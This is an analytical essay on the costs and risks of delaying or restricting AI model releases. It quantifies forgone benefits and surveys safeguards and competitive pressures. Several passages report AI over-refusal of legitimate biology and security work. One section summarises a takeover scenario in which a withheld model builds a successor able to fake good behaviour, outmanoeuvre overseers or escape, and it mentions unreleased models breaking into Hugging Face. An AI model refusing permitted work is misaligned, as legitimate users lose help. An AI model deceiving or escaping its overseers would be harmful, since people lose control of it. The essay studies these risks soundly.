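A threshold directly required only one of the six delays. Two others followed accidents, one followed bad behaviour in tests, and the delays of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview were judgement calls about misuse. Rewriting capability thresholds to account for benefits would therefore have affected few of these decisions.

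Apart from GPT-2, most of the delays lasted weeks, but the sample is small and probably misleading. It covers only two companies, the OpenAI cases of 2026 overlap, and developers chose to announce all six delays. Outsiders can't measure a delay if a company shelves a model without saying so. The table also omits Anthropic's current pause in general releases, which began too recently for its length to be known.

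OpenAI described some of its own losses, but neither company appears to have estimated what the public lost in any of these cases. That may not matter much for the shorter delays. Suppose Astra would have saved 100 lives a month, the invented figure from the first section. A 27-day delay would then have led to about 90 more deaths. If the delay did no other harm and the danger was a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the delay was worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.009 percentage points. If Astra would have saved 10,000 lives a month, the delay had to lower the chance by more than 0.9 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from four weeks of work.

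## How much benefit does a delay forgo?

Whether Astra's 27-day delay was worthwhile depends heavily on b, the benefit forgone per month. Nobody can observe b before a release, but researchers have measured much of what affects it, including how far new models outperform old ones, how long drugs take to reach patients, and how often safeguards block legitimate users.

### Better than what?

Estimates of AI's total value are a poor guide to b. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have wanted $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026.

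During a delay, people keep the tools they already have, so they lose only the new model's improvement over the best of those tools. For many people that improvement is small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and suggest that the average user can easily swap one tool for another.

An experiment in Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) shows how much the two measures can differ. Claude designed binders, which are small proteins that attach to a target in the body, as many medicines do. Typically, 10% to 15% of designs succeed. The success rate was 26.7% for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, or about double the usual rate. But it was 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which was available to everyone. A scientist using Opus 4.8 would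 have needed about 442 designs to get 100 working binders, compared with 375 using Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 succeeded and Mythos Preview failed on one important target, the protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, so scientists working on that protein may have lost nothing by not having Mythos Preview.

The gap is sometimes much wider. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 29.0% for the best older model in the comparison. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of difficult academic questions, it led by only about three percentage points. The same delay can therefore matter a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

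### Delaying a release and pausing development

Suppose a developer finishes one new model a year for ten years, and each saves 100 more lives a month than the one before. From the tenth model on, AI saves 1,000 more lives a month than it does today.

If the developer withholds the first model for three months but finishes the others on time, the loss is 3 × 100 = 300 lives. A restricted release reduces the loss. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical model of such decisions, uses one rate of benefit while only selected organisations have access and another after general release, so delaying general release forgoes only the difference. If the selected organisations could save 60 of the 100 lives a month, the loss would be 3 × 40 = 120 lives.

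Now suppose the developer stops all development for three months. Every model arrives three months late, and each late improvement costs 300 lives, so the total is 3,000. In general, if the improvements are b₁, b₂ and so on up to bₙ, and all of them arrive T months late, then

loss = T × (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) = T × B

where B is the benefit per month that AI finally reaches, beyond what existing models provide. A pause therefore costs T months of benefit at the final rate, although few of those losses occur during the pause itself. Most come years later, when people are still waiting for a model that would otherwise have arrived.

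The difference grows with longer delays. If the developer keeps training but releases nothing for two years, the public loses 100 lives a month in the first year and 200 a month in the second, or 3,600 in all. It then gets the newest model and is back on schedule. If development stops for two years, the public loses 24,000 lives. Anthropic's current pause in general releases doesn't cover training, so the smaller estimate fits it better, unless the lost revenue slows the company's later work.

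This explains why people reach such different totals. A developer defending a short delay usually has one model in mind, while Andreessen and Barnett were thinking about everything AI might eventually do. Someone who expects AI to eventually prevent a million deaths a month will count three million deaths for a three-month pause, and someone who expects superintelligence to extend lives greatly may count more. Their arithmetic can be sound, but they assume a different kind of delay and a much larger B than the developer does.

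The formula for a pause also assumes that nobody makes up the lost time. If the developer is back on schedule by the fourth model, only three improvements are late and the loss falls from 3,000 lives to 900. The loss falls further if other developers do not pause and the public can use their models.

The benefit a delay forgoes also depends on whether customers could have used the improvement earlier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines a developer that expands its service to customers after completing safety work, so finishing earlier brings the whole expansion forward. With the numbers chosen for the model, a unit of computing power becomes 5.5% more valuable each month, so the later steps of a gradual expansion are worth more and a delay forgoes more. But if the capacity to serve customers grows on a separate timetable, as it might when data centres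 are still under construction, finishing early gives people only what they can use at that date, and a delay can forgo little.

### Medicine

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The most advanced candidate is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. In *AI Meets IPF*, the drug's developers report positive results from a 71-patient phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works. The headline result was a gain of 98.4 millilitres in the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out.

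That is promising but far from proof. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the trial, told Drug Discovery News that the developers had largely followed the industry's standard approach to this disease, which had produced no new treatment in 14 years. Most earlier attempts had failed in later-stage trials.

Results for other AI-discovered drugs are mixed. IntuitionLabs cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of them passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Only about 40% passed phase 2, roughly the industry's usual rate. A trial of one, BEN-2293, failed to show that it worked, and the company Schrödinger stopped developing another after the treatment caused two deaths. AI seems to have helped more with making safer molecules than with predicting which ones will work.

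Making the molecule is also a fairly small part of the wait. According to Rentosertib Tracker's *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, rentosertib took 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, and about five years in total to reach phase 3, the large trials that come before approval. Even if a better model had eliminated those 18 months, patients would still have waited about three and a half years for further tests, and then for phase 3 and the regulator's decision. A news article, *OpenAI debuts GPT-Rosalind, a new limited access model for life sciences*, puts the usual time from laboratory to pharmacy at 10 to 15 years. Anthropic itself writes that many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

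None of this makes b zero. A candidate drug that is ready three months late may reach patients three months late, even if they don't get it until 2036. But if companies already have more candidates than they can afford to test, the extra ones would have had to wait anyway. The largest gains might come from choosing targets better. If 60% of drugs passed phase 2 instead of 40%, the same number of trials would produce 50% more successes. Withholding a model that could do this would forgo a very large benefit, but there is no sign of such a model in the trial results so far.

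### Science

Delay matters sooner in fields where people can check results quickly. Anthropic notes that most recent AI discoveries have come from such fields, and that each month AI agents were solving several of the Erdős problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics. If a proof requires a new model, withholding the model for three months delays the proof by about three months. By contrast, researchers still have to test a protein design in a laboratory for weeks before they know whether it works.

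Some results did depend on the newest models. Anthropic reports that nearly 50% of Claude Mythos 5.1's protein designs worked across 12 targets, though the earlier experiment used a different set of targets. The model also sped up seven free programs that biologists use, making them up to 2.5 times faster. Soon afterwards, an unreleased model made more than 30 programs about four times faster on average in under four weeks, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026).

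Anthropic is giving away the faster code, so biologists can benefit from a model they aren't allowed to use. Withholding a model therefore forgoes only part of what it could produce, because the developer can do some of the work itself and share the results. The lost benefits are those of projects that only outsiders would have thought of.

### The economy

The estimate of $172 billion a year depends heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. The median user would have accepted only $11.40 to give up AI for a month. The blogger stevenc81 points out that using the median instead of the average cuts the total to $16 billion, and prefers a figure of about $25 billion. But $172 billion could also be too low, because 12% of users turned down $500 and the researchers did not count any value above that amount.

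To estimate the value of one release from the value of all AI, suppose that a new model makes AI 5% more valuable to American consumers, a figure invented for illustration. A month's delay would then cost them about $720 million if the average is the right guide, or about $66 million if the median is. The break-even condition is measured in lives, so converting these losses also requires choosing a dollar value for a life. At $10 million per life, the loss would be equivalent to 72 lives using the average, or about seven using the median.

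Even 5% may be too high in the short run. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the total value of AI to users grew between March and July 2026 because more people used it, while the value per user fell slightly. Anthropic released Fable 5 during those months. The drop was small and the survey asked about hypothetical choices, but the result doesn't support the idea that a better model quickly becomes worth more to a typical user.

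Businesses, too, can use AI a great deal before they produce much more. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that Imas updates as new evidence arrives, found that studies of individual workers recorded gains before national statistics did. Imas did not see signs of AI in the national figures until March 2026. Forecasts for the next decade still differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs, according to Collis, expects 1.5 percentage points every year, more than 20 times as much over the decade.

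The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* traces such disagreements to how many tasks AI can do, how quickly firms adopt it, and how much they invest in the changes needed to use it well. If firms are still learning to use last year's model, receiving the next one three months late will hardly affect their output. The delay would matter more if the next model could do an entirely new set of tasks.

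### Blocked uses and trusted access

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology and had a weaker model answer them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months until the filters were better. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Fable 5 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 where its filters step in, so biologists lost the difference in performance between the two models while they waited.

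By August the company had reduced these interventions by about 85%. Most of the improvement went to people asking about health or schoolwork. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use it for their work.

Developers differ widely in how much they block. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research. Each task came in three versions that differed only in whether the protein came from a human, a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, or something more tightly controlled, such as a toxin. The models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

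A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good, because three of the models also answered nearly all of 15 further requests that any model should refuse. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the versions apart. It refused requests about the most dangerous proteins 79 percentage points more often than requests about harmless ones, yet ranked only seventh for refusals overall, so some developers could probably help more scientists without helping more attackers. But the requests came from templates, so these rates don't show how often the models refuse real scientists.

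Weidener and colleagues also point out that one refusal can end an automated project. If a model has an independent 5% chance of refusing at each step of a ten-step project, about 60% of such projects will finish (0.95^10).

People who defend computer networks have a similar problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 43.8% of defenders' requests for help securing systems, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 22.7% of those about looking for weaknesses. Words such as "exploit" made refusal 2.72 times as likely. Refusals were also more common when defenders explained that they had permission, apparently because the models treated the explanation as a trick.

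Anthropic has since loosened its cyber filters. Fable 5.1 let people look for software flaws but not build attacks that exploit them, and the company expected about 60% fewer interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Users who can switch to another model lose less from the filters, but this also makes the filters less effective at keeping dangerous help out of reach.

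Trusted-access programmes are meant to let vetted users do work that the filters block. OpenAI says in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". In April 2026 it offered its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected business customers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations around the world could get it from 11 September, almost five months later. Anthropic set up a similar programme for biologists with the US government. Only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page now invites life scientists to apply for access to that model's advanced abilities.

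How much of the benefit these programmes restore depends on whom they admit and how long vetting takes. Suppose a model would save 100 lives a month, 20 of them through research that the filters block, and a programme allows half of that research to go ahead. The remaining loss is 10 lives a month, compared with 100 if the developer delayed the whole model.

### A three-month delay in drug discovery

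Suppose a new model speeds up the stage in which chemists turn a target into a candidate drug, and its developer delays it for three months. If the model would halve the time this work takes, a team that had it could do six months' worth of work during the delay. Without it, the team does three months' worth, then finishes the rest in a month and a half once the model arrives. Its drug is therefore 1.5 months late rather than three. In general, each project falls behind by the length of the delay multiplied by the share of its time that the new model would have saved. The total loss is

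lives lost = N × a × T × g × k × v

These are the terms, with a low and a high assumption for each. T is three months in both cases.

| Assumption | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: projects at this stage that would use the model | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| a: share of projects that lead to an approved drug | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| g: share of the stage's time that the new model saves, compared with the best available model | 2% | 50% | 25 |
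| k: share of the time saved that reaches patients, instead of disappearing in a queue for trials | 25% | 100% | 4 |
| v: lives that each approved drug saves per month | 5 | 50 | 10 |

All these numbers are invented, but evidence limits the plausible range for some of them. If 85% of drugs pass phase 1 and 40% of those pass phase 2, about 34% pass both, and more will fail in phase 3 or before human trials begin. An approval rate of 5% to 10% is therefore reasonable. The low value for g is based on the protein experiment, in which the restricted model needed about 15% fewer designs than the available one. Designing binders is only part of this stage, so the overall time saved could be very small. The high value would require a model that automates much of the work.

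With the low assumptions, 10 of the 200 projects lead to approved drugs, and each drug reaches patients 3 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.015 months late, or about half a day. Because of the delay, the drugs together save 10 × 0.015 × 5 = 0.75 fewer lives. With the high assumptions, 50 drugs each arrive 1.5 months late, and together they save 50 × 1.5 × 50 = 3,750 fewer lives. The benefit forgone per month, b, is therefore between 0.25 and 1,250 lives.

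The estimate is most sensitive to g, the time saved compared with the best available model. If g falls to 2% and every other assumption stays high, the loss drops from 3,750 lives to 150. Lowering only the number of lives each drug saves would reduce it to 375. In the first section's example, the delay was worthwhile if the forgone benefit was below 400 lives, so it would be worthwhile at a loss of 150 but not at 3,750.

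A restricted release could also reduce the loss. If the developer immediately gave the model to the laboratories that run 80% of the projects, even the high estimate would fall to 750 lives.

Before deciding, a developer can narrow the range for g by giving the new model and the best available one the same task, as Anthropic did with its protein designs. Testing those designs in a laboratory takes weeks, so it can be done within a three-month delay.

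## Can holding a model back make the world less safe?

A delay leaves people without a better model, and it can also put them in new danger, which is a separate term, C, in the break-even condition. This could happen in four ways. Less careful rivals could take the lead, or a developer's staff could use the withheld model to build a more dangerous successor. Defenders could lack tools that attackers will soon have, and the public could discover AI's faults late and all at once. There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are, but some kinds of delay are clearly more likely to cause them than others.

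### Less careful rivals take the lead

Suppose a careful developer pauses development to build protections while its competitors carry on without them. The competitors attract its customers, researchers and investors, and one of them becomes the first to build the most dangerous models. The careful developer has less money for safety research and less influence over policy. This was Anthropic's main reason for no longer promising to pause, although Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

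The added harm depends on how far ahead the developer is, and on how much more careful it is than the company that would overtake it:

C = (increase in the chance that the rival leads) × (extra chance of catastrophe if it does) × H

In the first section's example, a three-month delay prevented an expected 500 deaths but led to 300 through forgone benefits, for a net saving of 200 lives. Suppose the delay also makes a rival 10 percentage points more likely to take the lead, and that this rival has a 0.3% chance of causing the catastrophe instead of 0.1%. Then C is 0.1 × 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 200 deaths, which cancels the net saving. If the developer is far enough ahead that the delay raises the rival's chance of taking the lead by only one percentage point, C is 20 deaths and the delay is still worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why "our rivals would overtake us" is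 not enough to rule out a short delay.

GovAI, the research institute that reviewed version 3 of Anthropic's policy, points to a longer defence by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and might find it easier to hire and raise money. He also doubts that one company pausing alone would alert others to the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

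Karnofsky also argues that a strict promise to pause can distort the tests it depends on. If crossing a threshold would force the company to pause, its staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions.

GovAI agrees that no company can solve the problem alone, but thinks a pause could have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and prompted others to act. It also thinks Anthropic, by its own reasoning, should push harder for laws that bind everyone.

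A more basic objection is that every developer can say the same about its rivals. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would gladly stop if the others did. They can't all be right, because the least careful company in a race doesn't make anyone safer by staying ahead. Outsiders therefore need evidence about each company's safeguards before they accept the argument from any of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciates Anthropic's honesty about the change, but objects that the company now relies on arguments that only Anthropic has to find reasonable.

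Restraint by one company can also spread to others. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies soon take more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". He says it works best for the leading company, and being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

Both sides can cite events since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the founders of three competing developers, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, agreed within hours. Trent is suspicious of this and thinks that slowing the frontier works as a "moat" for the companies already there. The founders could also agree in public without slowing down.

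Amodei next recommended a more burdensome measure, a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), Anthropic, acting alone, will wait only 14 days, though it may lengthen the period later. The newspaper sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up.

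Even people who want a much longer slowdown accept that rivals limit it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. They disagree about whether a pause would help persuade China to cooperate, but neither would let China take the lead.

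### A hidden model builds its successor

A developer that delays a release can keep using the model internally. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, but did not plan to release it for months. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, describe this as increasingly common.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 note from a blog associated with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that such gaps are dangerous. The note describes how an AI system might seize power:

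1. A developer lets a new model do AI research inside the company before the public can use it.
2. The model helps to build a more capable successor. If the model has goals that its developers didn't intend, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on.
3. The developer releases the successor, which is now capable of taking over.

The decisive mistake was trusting the first model with the research, although the disaster comes after its successor is released. By the time anyone tests the successor, it may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to withhold it, or escape. The company would also be under pressure to release it because it would be extremely useful. The note therefore advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its research and its own use of the model. For a model that can nearly automate AI research, the best policy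 would be to release it publicly before using it for that research.

Some recent evidence fits this account. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so they did damage without being publicly available. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, says that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". AI is also speeding up its own development. The Straits Times reports a November finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

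This evidence supports only part of the argument. It suggests that delaying release does little to prevent a takeover, which would make r, the share of the risk that the delay removes, small. It doesn't show that the delay makes a takeover more likely, because the developer's staff would probably use the model for research whether or not the public had it.

The delay can add to C only by doing harm indirectly. The note suggests that politicians and the public would be slower to realise what AI can do, that power would become more concentrated, and that outside safety researchers would lack the best models to study and work with. This is plausible, but the main illustration is *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario in which only one company and a few officials know what is coming. Outside inspectors could provide some of the missing scrutiny, though a few inspectors can't make a whole society aware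 of what is happening. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

The note also discusses the dangers of early release, including misuse. According to the note, delay probably reduces misuse for weeks or months, has an unclear effect over the next one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run because society gets less practice at defending itself. The note rates the catastrophic risk from models like Claude Mythos Preview as quite low and argues that Mythos Preview should have been released soon after training. That judgement may not hold for later models, since OpenAI rated a newer model Critical for cybersecurity two months later.

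The other danger is that competitors could use a released model to automate their own AI research, or train their models on its answers. The note calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. Early release could worsen the race described above, because a public model may speed up every company, not just its developer. A developer might reduce this danger by blocking such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do.

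If the delay was meant to prevent misuse, this mechanism is a risk substitution in Graham and Wiener's terms, because the same public faces less danger from criminals but more from an AI system that nobody controls, or from the few people who control one.

Slowing internal use addresses the problem more directly than releasing the model early. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic applied a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

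Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These are median estimates from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, postponing one training run while research continues harms people waiting for later models much less than the formula for a full pause implies, but it also gains very little time for safety work before dangerous abilities arrive.

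### Defenders go without the tools

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI wrote that month that "attackers will not wait", and its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against giving such models to only a very small number of partners. Criminals already use weaker models to write convincing scam messages and malicious software, and OpenAI expects the most advanced hacking abilities to spread beyond a few American companies soon. If defenders haven't fixed their systems by then, attackers will find the same flaws still open.

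OpenAI wanted to vet defenders and give the most powerful tools to those who passed the strictest checks. Small hospitals, schools and water companies, which often can't run such models themselves, would get help through security firms. Anthropic's programme was also meant to give defenders a head start, so the two companies differed mainly over how many defenders should get the tools first. That difference shrank when OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a few partners.

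Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's partners get a model that helps them repair 50 a week. If criminals get an equally good model after 16 weeks, the partners' head start will have let them fix 800 flaws, leaving 200. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the first day, the criminals would have had all 1,000 to choose from. Twice as many partners might repair all the flaws in ten weeks. But if the people who maintain the software can check only 50 repairs a week, extra partners will only add to the backlog. A similar backlog seems to have built up with the flaws Mythos Preview found.

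The need to equip defenders is therefore a good argument for a broad restricted release but a poor one for immediate public release. The argument is strongest against withholding a model from everyone, because spies may still steal it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that unreleased models are tempting targets for foreign adversaries. A thief would have hacking tools that no defender outside the company had used.

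This mechanism is often a risk transfer, because the organisations that get early access become safer while attackers turn to those left out, such as a small hospital that runs old software and has no security staff. If no outside defenders have access, the mechanism is closer to a risk offset, because the same people face attacks made with some other model.

The argument is weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a few days, but a new vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured before it protects anyone. A three-month head start might be enough to secure a network but would rarely be enough to prepare for an engineered virus, so a brief restricted release does less to make a later general release safe. Developers may have to block the most dangerous requests for much longer.

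*Beware delaying public deployment* also suggests that refusing dangerous requests hurts fewer defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. That is plausible, since in cybersecurity, looking for a flaw to fix is almost the same work as looking for one to exploit. But Claude Fable 5's filters at first blocked nearly all biology requests. Filters can avoid hurting biological defenders only if they are much more precise than that, or if vetted researchers can quickly get exemptions.

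### Problems appear late and all at once

When a developer releases models often, each differs only a little from the last. Users find each model's faults, criminals try to misuse it, and the developer can respond before releasing the next one. If a company that normally releases a model every four months skips one, the public gets eight months of progress at once with the next release. The public saw a jump of this kind in usefulness with Claude Fable 5. If a harmful ability improved as suddenly, schools, companies and police would have less time to adapt.

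Some of this learning doesn't require a public release. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Developers can do much of this work with models they haven't released, as OpenAI did when it built a safety test from the Hugging Face incident. But they can't easily learn inside the company how millions of people will use a model, how criminals will adapt, or how well institutions will cope. Lost learning is therefore a stronger objection to delays meant to prevent misuse than to delays meant to give developers time to study whether a model behaves well.

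Learning from mistakes also assumes that the mistakes are small. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and possibly do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, people could learn about the danger from a gradual release of such models only by suffering the harm. Wildavsky's case for trial and error has the same limit.

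Late discovery is a risk offset, because the delay prevents some misuse and accidents now but leads to larger ones later, and both affect much the same public. A developer can reduce the offset without giving up the delay. It could release the older, weaker model before the newer one instead of skipping it, or give early access to a small group of ordinary users as well as the security teams.

### Which delays cause which harm?

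The five ways of holding back are exposed to these mechanisms to very different degrees.

| Way of holding back | Less careful rivals lead | Hidden model builds successor | Defenders lack tools | Problems appear late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing training | Most exposed | Largely avoids it, if existing models also stop doing AI research | All defenders wait, including the developer's own | Limited, unless chips and methods keep improving |
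| Delaying release | Some exposure, through lost revenue | Highly exposed | Outside defenders wait | Exposed |
| Restricted release | Some exposure | Exposed, with a little more outside scrutiny | Eases it for those admitted | Partly exposed |
| Blocking some uses | Least exposed | Little exposure, since the public has the model | Affects defenders whose work the filters block | Affects only the blocked uses |
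| Never releasing | Some exposure, growing with time | Highly exposed | Outside defenders never get this model | Exposed when a successor comes out |

A measure that counters one mechanism can worsen another. Pausing training keeps a withheld model from building its successor but gives rivals time to catch up. Letting staff continue their research protects the company's lead but widens the gap between the models it has and those the public can use. A restricted release helps defenders without giving up much of the lead, so it often adds the least harm when the main danger is hacking, but it does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company.

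Anthropic combined several of these approaches in November. It paused general releases, postponed its next training run, and delayed the full internal deployment of one model. But its standard wait before a new model may help build the next is only 14 days. If the pause in releases lasts longer than that, staff could be using a model to develop its successor while the public is still waiting for it, which is the situation the July note warns about.

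## How long should people alive today want superintelligence delayed?

The largest losses anyone attributes to delay involve superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If it could cure ageing, everyone who died during the delay would miss centuries of life, but launching it too soon might kill everyone still alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about this choice for more than twenty years, and his answer depends heavily on whose lives count.

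### Ten million years for one percentage point

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by settling space late. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would forgo more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this argument that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument appears to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1% of the first billion years, while extinction would waste all of them. For a utilitarian who wants to maximize total well-being and counts future people, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

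Bostrom saw that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. This view counts only effects on particular people, here those already alive. They gain nothing from a good future that begins after they die, so they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before that future arrives. He didn't calculate how these risks compare in 2003.

### Where the 97% comes from

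Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long people alive today should want superintelligence delayed. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would soon die without it. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because doing nothing isn't safe either, with about 170,000 people dying every day.

His first model offers only two options, launching now or never. People live for about 73 years on average and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. At that rate people would live another 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life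 expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

### Waiting for safer AI

In practice people can also launch later. Research may make superintelligence safer in the meantime, but some people will die before the launch. In Bostrom's model, everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year until then, so

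life expectancy = 40 × (1 − S) + 1,400 × S × (1 − P)

- S is the share of people still alive at the launch, which is e^(−t/40) after t years.
- P is the chance of catastrophe at the launch.

The first part of the formula is the time people live before the launch, and the second part is the time they live after it.

Suppose that P is 20% today and that each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting another year removes about two percentage points of risk, while 2.5% of people die, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The exact solution is

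best delay = (1/k) × ln(P₀ × (m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁))

- P₀ is the chance of catastrophe today.
- k is the rate of safety progress (0.105 if a year's work removes a tenth of the risk).
- m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after the launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400.

Here the best delay is 0.67 years, or about eight months, but the choice of date makes little difference to life expectancy in the model. Waiting five years instead would lower it from 1,121 years to 1,094, a loss of about 2%, while reducing the chance of extinction from 19% to 12%.

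The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast or very slow. With a 50% risk today, the best delay is under a year if research removes 99% of the risk each year, because little risk soon remains. It is over nine years if research removes 10% a year. If research removes only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting barely lowers the risk.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

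Bostrom's first refinement is a discount rate, for people who care less about years that are further away. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 1,400 years expected after a successful launch shrink to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 years expected without a launch shrink to 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as never launching, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk in the two-option model falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting therefore usually lengthens the best delay.

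The second refinement assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which shortens the delay again. But even if life became 10,000 times better, people facing a high risk would still do well to wait, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life.

The third is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would bet their lives on a coin flip that could double their remaining years. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that twice as many years (after discounting) are worth only about 1.7 times as much, which makes people more cautious.

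These are some of his results. Each refinement is added to the ones before it, and the last column applies to the model with all three.

| Risk today | Share of risk removed per year | Basic model | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 1.0% |
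| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 7.5 months | Launch now | 4 months | 3.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50% | 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
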